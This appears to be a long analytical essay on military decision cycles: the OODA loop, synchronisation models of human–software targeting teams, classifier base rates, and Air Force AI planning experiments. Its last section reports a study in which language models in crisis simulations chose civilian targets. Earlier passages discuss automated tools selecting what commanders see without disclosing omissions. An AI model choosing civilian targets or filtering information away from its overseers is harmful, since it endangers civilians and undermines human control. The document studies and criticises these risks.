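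They therefore want commanders to consider not only speed but also synchronisation, which is how closely the force's understanding matches the situation when it acts. Their subject is cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence what people think and believe, and they do not test the idea. But it applies directly to the truck. If a family walks up to it ten minutes after the drone took its last picture, the picture is out of date however quickly the staff worked. Unlike a target for decisions per hour, a rule that somebody must look again in the two minutes before firing would address that problem.

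### What the four steps leave out

Simpson and colleagues accept the OODA loop as a theory of winning and losing, but find it inadequate for designing a command system because it omits the commander's concept of the operation, planning, delays and criteria for stopping. They build instead on the Dynamic OODA loop, which the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer developed from Boyd's model and control theory.

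Brehmer's loop starts with a mission. Staff collect information, make sense of it in light of the mission, plan, and issue orders. Units then act, but friction interferes and the effects take time to appear. Sensors pick up those effects, and the staff repeat the cycle until they complete the mission or someone calls it off.

Delays matter because people can act on information that their own actions have made out of date. Suppose a crew fires a rocket at the truck, and an officer then looks at a satellite image taken before the rocket landed. The truck still looks intact, so the officer may order a second strike on a wreck, just as rescuers arrive. A designer using Brehmer's model would at least know to ask how old the image is.

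A fight between pilots ends when one leaves or loses, so stopping is easy to overlook in the cockpit. A targeting network, however, can continue for as long as its staff have targets to process. Simpson and colleagues say that good command includes knowing when force is a proportionate response and when to move from battle to other kinds of operation. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation, and machines were poor at responding to signals of restraint as people might. This result gives designers a good reason to set stopping conditions in advance, although a wargame cannot establish what real forces would do.

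A Canadian defence researcher started from psychology. Bryant (2003), in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, objects to putting observation first, because people's goals and expectations already determine what they look for. His alternative uses two mental models. The conceptual model represents how the operation is supposed to go, and the situation model represents how things stand now. His loop has four phases:

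- **Critique:** The commander asks which parts of the plan would ruin it if they turned out to be wrong.
- **Explore:** Staff look for evidence on those questions while also watching for anything unexpected.
- **Compare:** They check the current situation against the plan.
- **Adapt:** The commander ignores a minor mismatch, changes the method or changes the goal.

In the critique phase, the staff would first ask what else the long tubes on the truck's back could be. If they might be water pipes, the staff should look for evidence of pipes as well as for more evidence of a launcher. Bryant makes doubt part of the procedure, so raising it no longer depends on one analyst feeling uneasy and speaking up.

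Bryant overstates some of his case against Boyd. He dates the use of the OODA loop to the mid-1950s, about twenty years before Boyd began to develop it, and Boyd's 1995 drawing includes an arrow from orientation back to observation. In a note to his later journal article, *Rethinking OODA* (2009), Bryant concedes that Boyd probably did not mean to exclude the influence of expectations. He admits in another note that the new loop has a weakness, since commanders who let the plan determine what they look for may miss something important that nobody thought to ask about.

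Grant and Kooter (2005), in *Comparing OODA & other models as Operational View C2 Architecture*, point out that Boyd was interested in strategy, not in the architecture of command systems. They compare OODA with other models of command and with the needs of network-centric warfare to work out how to re-engineer the loop.

An operational view, in their sense, is the part of a system's design that sets out who performs each task and what information they exchange. For the truck, it would have to specify who can challenge the label "launcher", who must hear about the challenge and whether the approval process pauses in the meantime, none of which is specified by the word "orient".

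Price fills part of the gap while keeping Boyd's model. His college teaches officers to prepare decision-support matrices before an operation. Each matrix lists the decisions a commander may face, the information needed for each, and the risks. Price expects JADC2 software to automate much of the work of collecting and presenting that information. The method restores planning and can save time when events follow one of the expected paths, but it helps much less when they do not.

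Greenwood and Hoffman also admire Boyd, but they propose a different cycle for higher headquarters: discovery, design, decide, and disseminate and monitor. They drop "act" because these headquarters direct other units and assess the results. Unlike Boyd, they make risk an explicit part of the decision. Two of Boyd's firmest supporters thus keep only one of his four steps, which makes it hard to argue that the original four are enough for a large command.

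### Raska's AI-driven loop

Raska keeps the four steps but treats the loop as an interface between human thought, machine assistance and autonomous systems. In his view, a pilot and an aircraft formed an early human–machine loop, and analysts working with algorithms form a later one. He expects an "AI-driven" loop over the next two decades, in which automated processes would increasingly handle decision and action as well as interpretation.

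Raska warns that this could produce a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability each interpret the same event and people can no longer tell which assumptions shaped the resulting picture. He draws on James Johnson's argument that automating the loop risks pushing human orientation aside. He acknowledges that the concept remains largely academic and theoretical.

Raska's version of the loop avoids the objection that it applies only to one person, because it allows any mixture of people and machines, but this makes it very general. A pilot, an analyst using Maven and a swarm of drones can all observe, orient, decide and act, but the differences between them are what matter for human control. Raska's recommendations are more useful than the restated model. He wants humans to be clearly responsible at every step, and commanders to be able to question and override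 what the software recommends.

### A survey of twelve experts

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues asked people with command-and-control experience whether the OODA loop was a good metaphor for how JADC2 operations are conducted. Of the twelve people who completed the survey, seven said yes, two said no, two said possibly and one did not know.

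In their written answers, several of the seven respondents who said yes added conditions or sounded resigned. One called the loop "as good as any", and another thought it suited active fighting but not the earlier period of deterrence, when there is more warning and less urgency. A respondent whose answer was counted as "possibly" called it a good start that many people use as a crutch.

Two respondents disagreed about scale. One thought the loop was a good metaphor if extended from a single unit to a whole theatre of war. The other thought it potentially useful for tactics but not at the higher levels where JADC2 would help commanders most, and preferred a network diagram linking people, machines and organisations. A third respondent was also counted as a "no", although they had written that they were "not quite sure" the loop was sophisticated enough. They suggested the joint targeting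 process instead.

All twelve respondents worked for one company, Sonalysts, and five could not say how JADC2 teams are structured. The researchers wanted ideas for a test environment in which to study the training of human–AI teams, and they told respondents who did not know JADC2 to draw on other command experience. The survey is therefore too small and indirect to show what experts in general believe, let alone whether the loop works. But it shows that people with relevant experience can disagree about the question of scale that also divides the published authors.

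### Metaphor, description and design rule

The survey's questions were only about a metaphor, and the OODA loop works well as one. It helps officers remember that interpretation comes between seeing and deciding, that every action changes the situation, and that the enemy is acting too. It can do this without accounting for every link in a network.

The loop describes individuals and small teams much better than it describes the whole network. The 1995 version does show how a large organisation's existing analysis guides what it observes next. An AI defence expert told Raska that "we task our systems based on what we have already analysed", which matches Boyd's arrow from orientation back to observation. But even Boyd's supporters treat the drawing as a simplification. Slightly East of New's *Boyd's OODA "Loop," Really Final Edition* calls it a schematic of three processes and the interplay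 among them. To describe JADC2, an analyst would have to draw many such schematics and add the messages, delays, shared software and lines of authority that connect them, and these additions would explain most of what can go wrong.

The usual design rule, to complete the loop faster than the enemy, is the weakest use of the model. It assumes a single enemy cycle, ignores the quality of the decision and gives no reason to stop. Boyd's 1987 advice to build trust and let subordinates use their judgement is much better, but a targeting network also needs people independent enough to disagree. Its designers have to decide how recently someone must have looked at the target, what happens when a link fails and how an analyst reports doubts to the officer who can cancel the strike. They also have to find out whether the officer can receive those doubts in time when the software, the analyst and the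 officer work at different speeds.

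## What happens when decision cycles of different speeds are linked

Software usually speeds up some steps of the targeting cycle but not others. Suppose a force needs 60 minutes to find a target, 10 for an officer to decide, 5 to assign a weapon and 25 to carry out the strike, or 100 minutes in all. If new software cuts finding and assignment to one minute each, the total falls to 37 minutes. The officer still takes 10 minutes to decide, but that share of the total has risen from 10 per cent to 27 per cent.

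The strike takes longer than the officer's ten-minute decision, although anyone looking for more time to save could easily mistake the officer for the bottleneck. Removing the officer would save the same ten minutes as before. The force may also be able to shorten the cycle without giving the officer less time. If an aircraft spends at least ten minutes flying to the target, the officer can decide during the flight, and the whole cycle takes 27 minutes. That would require a rule that the crew cannot release a weapon until the approval arrives, and having an aircraft already on its way may add to the pressure to approve.

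The commander is only one source of delay, because exchanging information also takes time. In *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, Lu, Ma and Wang (2022) add up the times of the four OODA steps for a simulated tank battle. Their formula counts the time needed to exchange information in all four steps but the commander's thinking time only once, so taking a minute off each exchange saves four times as much as taking a minute off the thinking. They assumed this formula and did not measure it.

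Adding up step times works for a single target that passes through the steps in order. In a network, many cycles run at once and affect each other. A program that keeps sending target nominations may rush the officer who reviews them, and the program may have to wait if the officer does not answer. Describing the strength of these effects, called coupling, requires a different kind of model.

### Decision cycles as clock hands

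Scientists at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group use an equation that the Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised for oscillations such as those in chemical reactions. Other researchers have applied it to audiences that start to clap in time and crowds that fall into step.

In the Australian version, each agent, whether a person or a program, is like a clock hand that goes round the OODA loop instead of the hours. The hand's position, called its phase, shows whether the agent is observing, orienting, deciding or acting. Each hand turns at its own natural speed when nothing else affects it. *Modelling distributed decision-making in Command and Control using stochastic network synchronisation* (Kalloniatis, McLennan-Smith and Roberts, 2020) uses links between the hands to represent formal and informal communications, and coupling to represent the strength of each relationship.

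Each decision cycle can be pictured as a clock hand that makes one turn per cycle. Coupling slows the hand that is ahead and speeds up the one behind, which pulls them together. The pull varies as the sine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they point the same way, strongest when they are a quarter turn apart, and zero again at half a turn.

Take a program with natural speed *p* and a slower human reviewer with natural speed *r*. Call the program's lead *g*, and let each pull on the other with strength *s*:

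- program's actual speed = *p* − *s* × sin(*g*)
- reviewer's actual speed = *r* + *s* × sin(*g*)

The program's lead grows at a rate equal to its speed minus the reviewer's, which is (*p* − *r*) − 2*s* × sin(*g*). The two stay in step only if this rate is zero, so sin(*g*) must equal (*p* − *r*) / (2*s*). Because a sine is never greater than 1, this is possible only if their natural speeds differ by at most 2*s*. When the two speeds are added, the pulls cancel, leaving *p* + *r*. If both agents turn at the same speed, that speed is therefore the average of *p* and *r*.

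The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) gives the same threshold in terms of a single coupling number shared by the two agents, which equals 2*s* here. In its example, the agents' natural speeds differ by 1, and they drift apart forever at a shared coupling of 0.9 but lock together at 1.01. For larger groups, *Asymptotic phase-locking dynamics and critical coupling strength for the Kuramoto model* (2020) distinguishes between coupling strong enough for a locked state to exist and coupling strong enough for a group to reach one from its particular starting positions.

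### A fast program and a slow reviewer

Suppose the program completes one cycle a minute and the reviewer takes ten minutes for each case, or 0.1 cycles a minute. Their speeds differ by 0.9, so they need a coupling of at least 0.45 to stay in step. Both then run at 0.55 cycles a minute, or one cycle every 1.8 minutes. The program takes nearly twice as long as it would alone, and the reviewer has less than a fifth of their usual time.

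At a coupling of 0.45, the program stays a quarter of a cycle ahead of the reviewer, or about one OODA step. Doubling the coupling reduces the lead to a twelfth of a cycle. *Complexified Synchrony* (2024) notes that the lead disappears completely only if the natural speeds are identical or the coupling is infinitely strong.

Coupling can also work in one direction, so that either the program slows to the reviewer's pace or the reviewer speeds up to the program's. Either way, the coupling must be at least 0.9, because one agent has to make up the whole difference in speed. The table applies the equations to several cases.

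| Coupling | Program, cycles a minute | Reviewer, cycles a minute | Reviewer's time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 10 minutes |
| Mutual, 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 2.9 minutes |
| Mutual, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.8 minutes |
| Only the program responds, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 minutes |
| Only the reviewer responds, 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 minutes |
| Only the reviewer responds, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 minute |

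The equations describe any two oscillators, so applying these numbers to human control is an inference. If the inference holds, we can learn little about who is in control from knowing that a person and a program are in step, because they are in step both when the reviewer has ten minutes for each case and when the reviewer has one. A weak pull can also be harmful. With a one-way coupling of 0.5, the reviewer rushes through each case in four minutes, and the program still completes four cycles for each one the reviewer completes.

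The equations also set no limit on how fast the reviewer can work. A real reviewer with 1.8 minutes to do ten minutes' work will probably skip some of it, and the model does not record what they skip.

A rule that the program must stop until a person approves works as a gate rather than a pull, because the program waits however large the difference in speed. But the gate controls only the program. If nominations pile up, the growing list can still push the reviewer to work faster, so a design with a firm approval step may also contain the kind of coupling that weakens it.

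### Two forces in combat

Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, connected the clock hands to a model of combat. They started from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in which each side's losses depend on the size of the opposing force and how lethal it is. They then multiplied a force's physical lethality by its organisational effectiveness:

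organisational effectiveness = internal synchrony × (1 + sin(lead)) / 2

Internal synchrony runs from 0, when the members' phases are spread evenly around the cycle, to 1, when all members are at the same point. The lead is how far the force's average phase is ahead of the enemy's. A fully synchronised force scores 0.5 when it is level with the enemy and 1 when it is a quarter of a cycle ahead. Beyond that its score falls, returning to 0.5 when it is half a cycle ahead. A force a quarter of a cycle behind scores 0.

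Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a force can lose if pursuing a larger lead makes it less coordinated. A fully synchronised force with a lead of a twelfth of a cycle scores 0.75, while a force with the ideal lead but a synchrony of only 0.6 scores 0.6.

The peak at a quarter-cycle is an assumption, not a result of the simulations. Ahern and colleagues chose a sine so that the advantage would vary smoothly all the way round the circle. *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022), whose team shares a member with Ahern's, uses a different version, in which the worst position halves the harm a side does to its competitor and the best increases it by half. A force a quarter of a cycle behind is therefore harmless in Ahern's model but still dangerous in the 2022 one.

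The main simulation by Ahern and colleagues set a hierarchy, Blue, against a random network, Red. Blue had one commander, four subordinates and 16 people below them. Red also had 21 members, but any two of them had a 40 per cent chance of a direct link. Blue's coupling was 8, to represent the tight discipline of a regular army, and Red's was 0.5, to represent the looser habits of an insurgent group. Both sides started with equal strength and weapons. The researchers varied how far ahead of the other each side tried to stay.

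Red won over a wider range of settings, which the researchers attribute to its better-connected network, but its members were also slightly faster on average, at 0.551 against 0.503. When both sides aimed for a lead of a quarter-cycle, neither could hold one, and Red won because its extra speed gave it a brief advantage at the start. The result therefore reflects both structure and speed, and does not establish that networks beat hierarchies.

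Losses could also change how the two sides made decisions. When losses weakened each side's ability to follow the other's cycle, Red did even better. When losses made each side concentrate harder on its opponent, the contest became nearly even. But in one run, Red concentrated so hard on Blue that its own members fell out of sync with one another and its effectiveness collapsed.

In another scenario, Blue had 50 linked units and had to move reserves to the five that were fighting. Some internal coupling helped, but too much produced an "introspective" force, whose members responded to each other and neglected the enemy. A headquarters that spends its day keeping its own staff aligned may have the same problem, though this is an inference.

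### Speed, lead and bystanders

In these models, speed alone does not determine which group is ahead. McLennan-Smith and colleagues show that one group can hold a steady lead over another only if the coupling between them outweighs the difference in their average speeds. Otherwise the faster group repeatedly overtakes the slower one. In one of their examples, Blue could succeed while deciding somewhat more slowly than Red, but only Blue was trying to stay ahead, and it could replace its losses a little faster than Red could. This agrees with Price's view that a side can hold the initiative without moving faster.

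Trying to get very far ahead of an opponent can have side effects. Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a neutral group, Green, to the contest between Blue and Red. Their example is Afghanistan after 2001, where the NATO-led coalition fought the Taliban while training other Afghans to take over the country's security. Green did not try to get ahead of anyone, but it could end up ahead of Blue when Blue tried to stay nearly half a cycle ahead of Red. At one level of coupling, no stable arrangement existed when Blue aimed for a lead of roughly 0.30 to 0.43 of a cycle.

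Blue was ahead of both Green and Red, with Green also ahead of Red, only in a very narrow "sweet spot" of settings. Zuparic and colleagues say such results need interpretation from outside the model. Green's lead might be a risk for Blue, or a way to win Green's trust. The model does not treat Green as people a strike could kill, so it cannot show whether a faster force would harm more or fewer civilians.

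### How many people one leader can keep in step

Coupling has no obvious unit, so researchers need a way to measure its strength. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith (2023), in *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto*, derived it from the size at which teams lose coordination, which published estimates put at five to eight people. Data on software projects are consistent with this, showing lower productivity in teams of nine or more.

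Their earlier equations divided each person's coupling by the number of people that person worked with. This implied that one person could keep pace with any number of teammates, which they now call "manifestly wrong". In the new version, they divide by the number of links at both ends, because sending and receiving information both take effort. In a team of five where everyone talks to everyone, each person has four links, so the strength of each link is the basic coupling divided by 16 (4 × 4). In a team of nine, they divide by 64 (8 × 8). Each person in the larger team has twice as many links, but each link is a quarter as strong, so the total pull on that person is half as much as in the team of five.

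A group needs fewer links when subordinates deal only with their leader. In a group of nine, the leader has eight links and each subordinate has one, so the coupling is divided by only eight. With the coupling set to suit a team limit of eight, the largest organisation a leader could keep in step had roughly nine to 14 members, or the leader plus about eight to 13 subordinates.

They compared this result with research on the span of control, the number of people one supervisor can manage. Many twentieth-century studies found a median of 10 and a maximum of 14, which fits the result. But the management theorist Lyndall Urwick recommended no more than six, and a study of health systems found that staff engagement fell only once a supervisor had 16 to 20 people. The estimates vary so widely that agreement with some of them is a weak test. The researchers also chose the new form of the equation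 because it produces a limit, so only the size of the limit could count as a prediction.

The calculation does not show how many AI programs an officer can supervise. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith deliberately considered teams without technological support and assumed that recruitment, training and biology keep members' speeds within a narrow range. Software can fall far outside that range. In the simplest version of their formula, the number of teammates an agent can keep pace with is inversely proportional to the gap between its speed and the team's average. If the person furthest from the average can keep pace in a team of eight, a program twice as far from it could do so only in a team of about four. This too is an inference, but it suggests that adding one very fast member is harder than adding another person.

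### When an outside influence fails

Gallant, Roberts and Kalloniatis (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Linear Influence in Synchronisation Dynamics*, studied a network of 300 agents and one outsider who could influence them but not be influenced by them. The agents' natural speeds ranged from 1 below the group's average to 1 above it. The outsider's links to the agents varied randomly from moment to moment, to represent occasional nudges.

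They found three kinds of behaviour, which depended on the outsider's speed:

- **Captured:** When the outsider ran at 1 above the average, the whole group moved close to that speed and stayed together.
- **Stretched:** At about 2.4 above the average, the outsider pulled some members along much more than others. The group's synchrony fell from its usual 0.95 to about 0.74.
- **Decoupled:** At 3 above the average, the group ignored the outsider and went back to its own pace.

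These figures are for one strength of influence. Stronger influence let the outsider capture the group from further away. Replacing random links with constant ones had the same effect, but the group then lost more of its synchrony when it finally stretched.

The researchers were interested in social influence on groups such as online communities, and they had no field data. They also assumed that the link between each member and the outsider weakens as the two move apart in phase, which makes it easier for the group to escape.

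If the result does carry over to targeting, a supervisor who can only nudge a network of much faster programs may have no lasting effect on their pace, and software that works faster than a staff may speed up only the analysts who are already quickest. Colleagues who should be checking the same case would then be working on different ones. Neither effect applies to a supervisor who can stop the programs.

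### What the models have and have not been tested against

Most of the checks so far have been mathematical. Ahern and colleagues, and Zuparic and colleagues, compared simplified equations with full simulations and found good agreement in many cases. The simplified equations are therefore useful, but both sets of results are for invented forces. The team-size study comes closest to a test against data on real organisations. McLennan-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that validating all such models, including their own, "is a challenge".

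Real headquarters also differ from a model in which every cycle runs at a steady speed. Kalloniatis, Macleod and La (2009), in *Process versus Battle-Rhythm*, note that headquarters often combine planning, which follows a set process, with monitoring on several timescales. The main cycle is the battle rhythm, the headquarters' regular routine. Suppose a commander considers new targets at a meeting every morning at eight. A nomination that arrives at five past eight will wait almost a day, whether the software took a minute or an hour to produce it. Changing the meeting schedule would reduce this delay more than making anyone work faster.

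A single figure for synchrony can also hide differences between local and overall synchrony. In a simulation in *Self-Synchronisation in C2 Networks* (Dekker, 2013), units in a hierarchy began to synchronise with their neighbours before the whole force had synchronised. Similarly, each cell in a targeting network might work smoothly with the next while people at opposite ends are working from different pictures of the situation.

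Even complete synchrony would not guarantee good judgement. *Functional role of synchronization* (2025) notes that the standard analysis explains when oscillators synchronize but not what purpose this serves. People who share a mistaken picture, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, can be perfectly synchronized. A second analyst who starts late and goes back to the original video would lower a team's synchrony but might catch the mistake.

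Knowing an agent's phase also doesn't tell us what it is looking at. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes AI agents that seek out information on their own initiative. Such an agent chooses which sources to consult and so determines what evidence the commander has to reason with. It therefore takes over part of the decision while still in the "observe" phase.

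## Machine analysis and recommendation: what it adds and how it fails

Most military AI works in the observe and orient steps of the loop. It finds objects in images, picks out signals, combines records, searches for patterns, summarises reports and, more recently, recommends actions. According to Wood and colleagues, decision-support software dates from the 1970s. Early programs used decision trees that specialists built by hand, so anyone who doubted a result could in principle trace it to a rule. Machine-learning programs learn patterns from large sets of examples. They can handle material for which nobody could write complete rules, such as thermal images, seismic readings, phone calls and social-media posts, but users have no written rule to check when they doubt a result.

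Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and other sources, and Palantir says users can set their own conditions for automatic alerts. Clearview AI's product only matches faces. The company claims to hold ten billion images, including two billion from Russian social media, and has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues consider its overall reliability unclear. A wrong match can be hard to notice because the photograph may be a clear image of a real person, with only the name wrong.

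All these programs use known information to estimate something unknown, such as what an object is, who a person is or where a truck will go next. Economists call this prediction, even when it concerns the present. People still have to decide what the force is trying to achieve, how much evidence is enough, how much harm to civilians to accept and whether to attack.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

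In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay build on this difference to argue that machine learning has made prediction cheaper and so raised the value of good data and clear judgement. As Georgia Tech summarises their argument, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, prediction, judgement about how best to act in line with one's goals and values, and action.

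The reasoning comes from the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When printers become cheaper, people buy more ink. Likewise, if software lets a staff produce 500 target nominations a day instead of 50, ten times as many nominations depend on correct data and on someone deciding which attacks are worth making.

Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints the two consequences for war that Goldfarb and Lindsay identify. Armed forces that adopt AI will tend to become more complex, because they need people to handle data and judgement across many tasks. Opponents will also attack the data and the judgement, and might, for example, park trucks carrying pipes where analysts expect launchers. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy rather than swift robotic wars.

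Their title says that AI "increases the importance of humans", which can sound more reassuring than it is. They show that a force would gain from more and better judgement, but a commander can still get ten times as many predictions and keep the same three reviewers. In a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, the paper says that organisations will be able to make more predictions, but that the overall effect on their decisions is "indeterminate".

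Goldfarb, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans argue that prediction and judgement are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult", according to The Living Library's summary of their paper, *Prediction Judgment and Complexity*. In complex settings, much depends on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the decision. A ship's captain can use judgement to write a rule in advance for incoming missiles, which software can then apply. For a truck beside some houses, the possible combinations of evidence, people and military need are too many to list beforehand.

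### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose a force has records on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, correctly flags 90 per cent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 lawful targets and 99 of the other 9,900 people. More than half of the 189 people on the resulting list are not lawful targets.

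The program still sorts 9,891 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 98.9 per cent accuracy. But an officer who picked a name from the list would have a slightly less than even chance of picking a lawful target.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare the targets are. In the table, the program stays the same and only the population changes.

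| Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

A program that performed well against an armoured brigade, where most vehicles are military, could therefore do badly in a city. Test results mean little unless the test had roughly the same mix of targets and civilians as the place where the force will use the program.

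Suppose engineers make the program stricter, so that it wrongly flags only one person in 1,000 but finds only 60 of the 100 lawful targets. The list shrinks to about 70 names, of which 60 are correct. Compared with the first setting, the force misses 30 more lawful targets and wrongly flags 89 fewer people. Choosing between the settings is a judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, but an engineer may have made it months before any officer saw a name.

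Checking the 189 names against a second source can help even more. If that source has the same error rates, about 81 lawful targets and only one other person remain. But this works only if the second source makes its mistakes for different reasons than the first.

Two independent sources that are each wrong once in 100 cases will both be wrong about once in 10,000. If all their errors come from the same outdated database, they will both be wrong once in 100. Even if only half of each source's errors come from the database, both will be wrong about once in 200. In the example with 189 names, a second source that repeated the first one's errors would leave all 99 wrong names on the list.

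The officer may see two confirmations on the screen in each of these cases. Their value depends on where each source got its information, so somebody has to record that and show it to the officer.

### Can software orient?

Goldfarb and Lindsay see plenty of room for machines where the data are good. Johnson (2022) sees much less, arguing in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that AI cannot reliably complement human orientation in a strategic situation, let alone replace it.

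One of Johnson's reasons is that an enemy reacts. He quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that war directs the will at something "that reacts". If a model is trained on last year's launchers, its training data come from before the enemy adapted to it. Data may also be scarce, biased or deliberately false. There is no large dataset of past nuclear wars, for instance, so developers would have to train a system for nuclear crises on simulations, which contain the developers' own assumptions.

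Johnson also thinks people reason in ways that machine learning does not. They can look for the best explanation of something new to them and notice that they are unsure. He grants that human rules of thumb produce biases and blind spots, but says they also allow quick judgements under stress. He argues that no program can encode everything people care about in war, including mercy and when a state should seek peace.

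Johnson expects the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement to blur, because tired and hurried people tend to defer to machines, organisations bend intelligence to suit their politics, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system gains power over a decision-maker's "cognitive intake" if it selects what the person sees without disclosing what it left out. The officer may judge freely and still be wrong if a summary includes the truck's suspicious radio call but omits three earlier sightings of it delivering pipes.

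Johnson also does not accept that limiting AI to small tactical tasks would contain the risk, because a tactical decision can have strategic effects. For example, a strike on the wrong building could draw another country into a war.

Johnson's argument is mostly conceptual, and he does not measure how often machines or people misread a situation. The article appeared in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and its claims about how machines reason and cope with novelty have aged badly. His points about the enemy and the data have held up better, because a more capable model may still have to work from outdated data, such as a five-year-old photograph.

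### The Air Force's planning experiments

Supporters of automation point out that headquarters staff already receive more data than they can read and have more possible actions than they can compare. A crew choosing how to attack one target may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link, all at the same time.

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether software can help with command and control. Each experiment in the original series dealt with a small part of that process. The Air Force divides the whole process into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

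The first experiment took place in 2025. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with prototype software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a target the crew had already identified. Six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided and had two weeks to build their tools. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with about the same accuracy.

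Officials gave quite different accounts of the AI tools' speed in the same experiment. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. By that account, the tools finished a set of plans 120 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per plan and gets a factor of 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times as fast.

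The general also said that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. These errors are compatible with the official finding on accuracy, since people make mistakes too. But they are harder to catch than absurd ones, because an officer needs expertise and time to spot an unsuitable sensor.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem. The tools therefore ranked their solutions, partly by what the commander wanted to achieve. A busy officer would probably look only at the first few, so the officer's choice would depend much more on the ranking than on the 300 options.

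Software faults can be easier to fix than human ones. In one company's tool, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. But that one fault had made at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid.

The third experiment, in September 2025, required people and machines to produce complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, routes and timing. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were workable. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable.

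Ohlund explained some of this gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations but not space, cyber or naval ones, and one was an airman with two years' training. The people and the tools received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use. The experiment's comparison is also between the best tool and typical people.

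Even so, the result poses a problem for Johnson's argument, because the task was new and the people coped badly with it. Many forgot or misremembered the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. But the test was much easier for the software than a war would be. People had checked the data in advance, whereas an enemy would try to corrupt them. Staff also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully handle them.

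Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out. He listed risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces as factors but did not mention civilians, so the 97 per cent figure does not measure what share of the plans were lawful.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in one experiment. The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added the support each option would need. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose crew a week earlier had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six. A week's practice may account for some of the improvement.

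Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026), and neither account gives the share of plans that would have worked. Errors accumulate across linked tools as they do across handovers between people. If three linked tools were each right nine times in ten and none corrected another's errors, only about 73 plans in 100 would be sound.

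The next experiment, in July 2026, moved towards ambiguous problems. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as wanting people to weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". Such problems are hard to score because two experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan is acceptable. Solving them is also closer to what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgement than choosing a weapon for a known target is.

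### Language models and civilian targets

A workable plan can still be illegal, so Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets language models chose to attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations across three regions. Drinkall measured how often the models chose civilian targets and dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, and scored the strikes for civilian casualties.

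All three models chose civilian objects as targets in some simulations, which breaks the legal rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the crises' early turns to 27.7 in their late turns.

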